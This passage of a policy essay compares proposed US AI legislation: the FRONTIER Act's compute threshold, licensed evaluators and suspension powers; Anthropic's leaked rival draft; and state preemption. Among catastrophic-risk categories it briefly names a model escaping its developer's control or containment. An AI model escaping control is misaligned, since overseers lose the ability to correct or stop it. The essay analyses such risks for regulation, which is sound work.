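This reply is only partly convincing. It supports the part of the Convention that made the Syrian attacks illegal, but that part failed to stop them. Also, every illegal use of chlorine as a chemical weapon involves poisoning someone, whereas a single criterion for all misuse of AI would have to cover most of the criminal code.

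Separate rules for separate harms would avoid much of this difficulty. A narrow list with strict customer checks could work for the most dangerous knowledge about pandemic viruses, which few people need. For software flaws, governments would have to rely more on access for defenders, quick patching and prosecution. The objection is strong against a single treaty for all of AI, but much weaker against borrowing parts of the Convention for particular dangers.

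### The main bill in Congress

The most developed AI bill before the US Congress in late 2026, the FRONTIER Act, focuses on developers rather than their customers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), it would cover general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the abandoned export-control entry for model weights. Companies with larger revenues and AI budgets would have more duties.

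The bill centers on catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also fit one of several descriptions, such as a model giving help that isn't publicly available with a biological or cyber weapon, or escaping its developer's control.

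Unlike a general purpose criterion, the bill selects models by computing power and defines the danger by its outcome, so a user's purpose doesn't decide whether a model is covered. The bill would also leave out much ordinary misuse. There are no reports, for example, that the South Korean bank attacks killed anyone or caused damage on the scale of the bill's threshold.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) deals sensibly with one problem that weakened the earlier export rule, which would have stopped covering closed models once a comparable open-weight model appeared. The bill excludes information that people can already get from a source other than a general AI model. A developer therefore couldn't rely on that exclusion just because a rival's open-weight model gives the same answer.

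Its computing threshold looks less durable. Under the bill, officials would review the figure at least every two years and could raise it but not lower it. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every 8.5 months, as it did for one image classifier, it falls about sevenfold in two years. Two years after a model is trained with 7 × 10²⁶ operations, an equally capable one could then be trained with few enough to fall outside the bill.

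The largest developers would have to hire independent verification organisations, licensed by the Commerce Department, to inspect them. These organisations could see unredacted records at any time, and would judge whether a developer's precautions make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is close to a legal version of the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. The organisations would also have to tell the department within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

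The sponsors' summary includes no requirement that developers identify their customers. An evaluator could still introduce managed access by concluding that a model is acceptable only if the developer limits its most dangerous abilities to vetted users. That would leave a great deal to the evaluator's judgement, so it matters who can become an evaluator.

### Anthropic's rival draft

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the bill sets a similar threshold for blocking a model, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The disagreement is mostly about who checks the models and who may block one.

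Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but wouldn't need a licence. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks.

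That is a serious risk whenever a company chooses its own examiner, and the FRONTIER Act doesn't remove it, since developers would hire their evaluators under that bill too. But an evaluator would risk losing its licence. The department would have to revoke it if models the evaluator had verified turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless the evaluator had found the problem and recommended a fix that the developer didn't make.

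The two designs differ most on emergencies. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model directly. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the secretary could renew a final order based on a new finding. The secretary would have to state the reasons for an order and the conditions for lifting it, and the developer could challenge it at a quick hearing and then in court.

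Anthropic's draft would require the department to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm of blocking the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

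Anthropic's caution is understandable after the June shutdown, which a judge might well have refused to order on the published evidence. But delay is especially harmful if a developer is about to publish a model's weights, since no order can recall them afterwards. The FRONTIER Act handles this better by allowing a temporary stop first and a challenge soon after. Calvin's criticism also seems right, because a court can't weigh a restriction properly if it considers the harm on only one side.

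However, the FRONTIER Act might not prevent another letter like the one in June. The Act would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but the June letter relied partly on the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, which officials could argue is a different ground.

Hashim credits Anthropic's draft with improving on the FRONTIER Act in company security and in dealing with models that escape containment. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson who said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Hashim's larger complaint is that the department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe, so any tightening would need another act of Congress. The supercomputer controls kept a useless measure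 for years, which is a good reason to prefer a law that officials can update.

### State law and the prospects for a bill

Both proposals would override some state laws. California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties of this kind on developers. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children and apply their general laws, and their attorneys general could help enforce the federal act. An earlier draft from June would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

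Anthropic's draft covers much the same state laws, but Hashim reports that it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Anthropic has said it will rewrite its wording on state law, which it called "not precise enough".

Dozens of advocacy groups want something stricter than either proposal. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by signatory ARI (2026), they asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close on standards and audits but not on state law.

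None of this is law yet. The bill-tracking site LegiScan's page *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July and nothing later as of September. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating their own bipartisan bill in September, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Three House members released an outline for another bill on 19 November, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

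Time is short because any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse. Democrats are set to control both chambers of the next Congress (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). The FRONTIER Act has three sponsors from each party, so it could return in some form.
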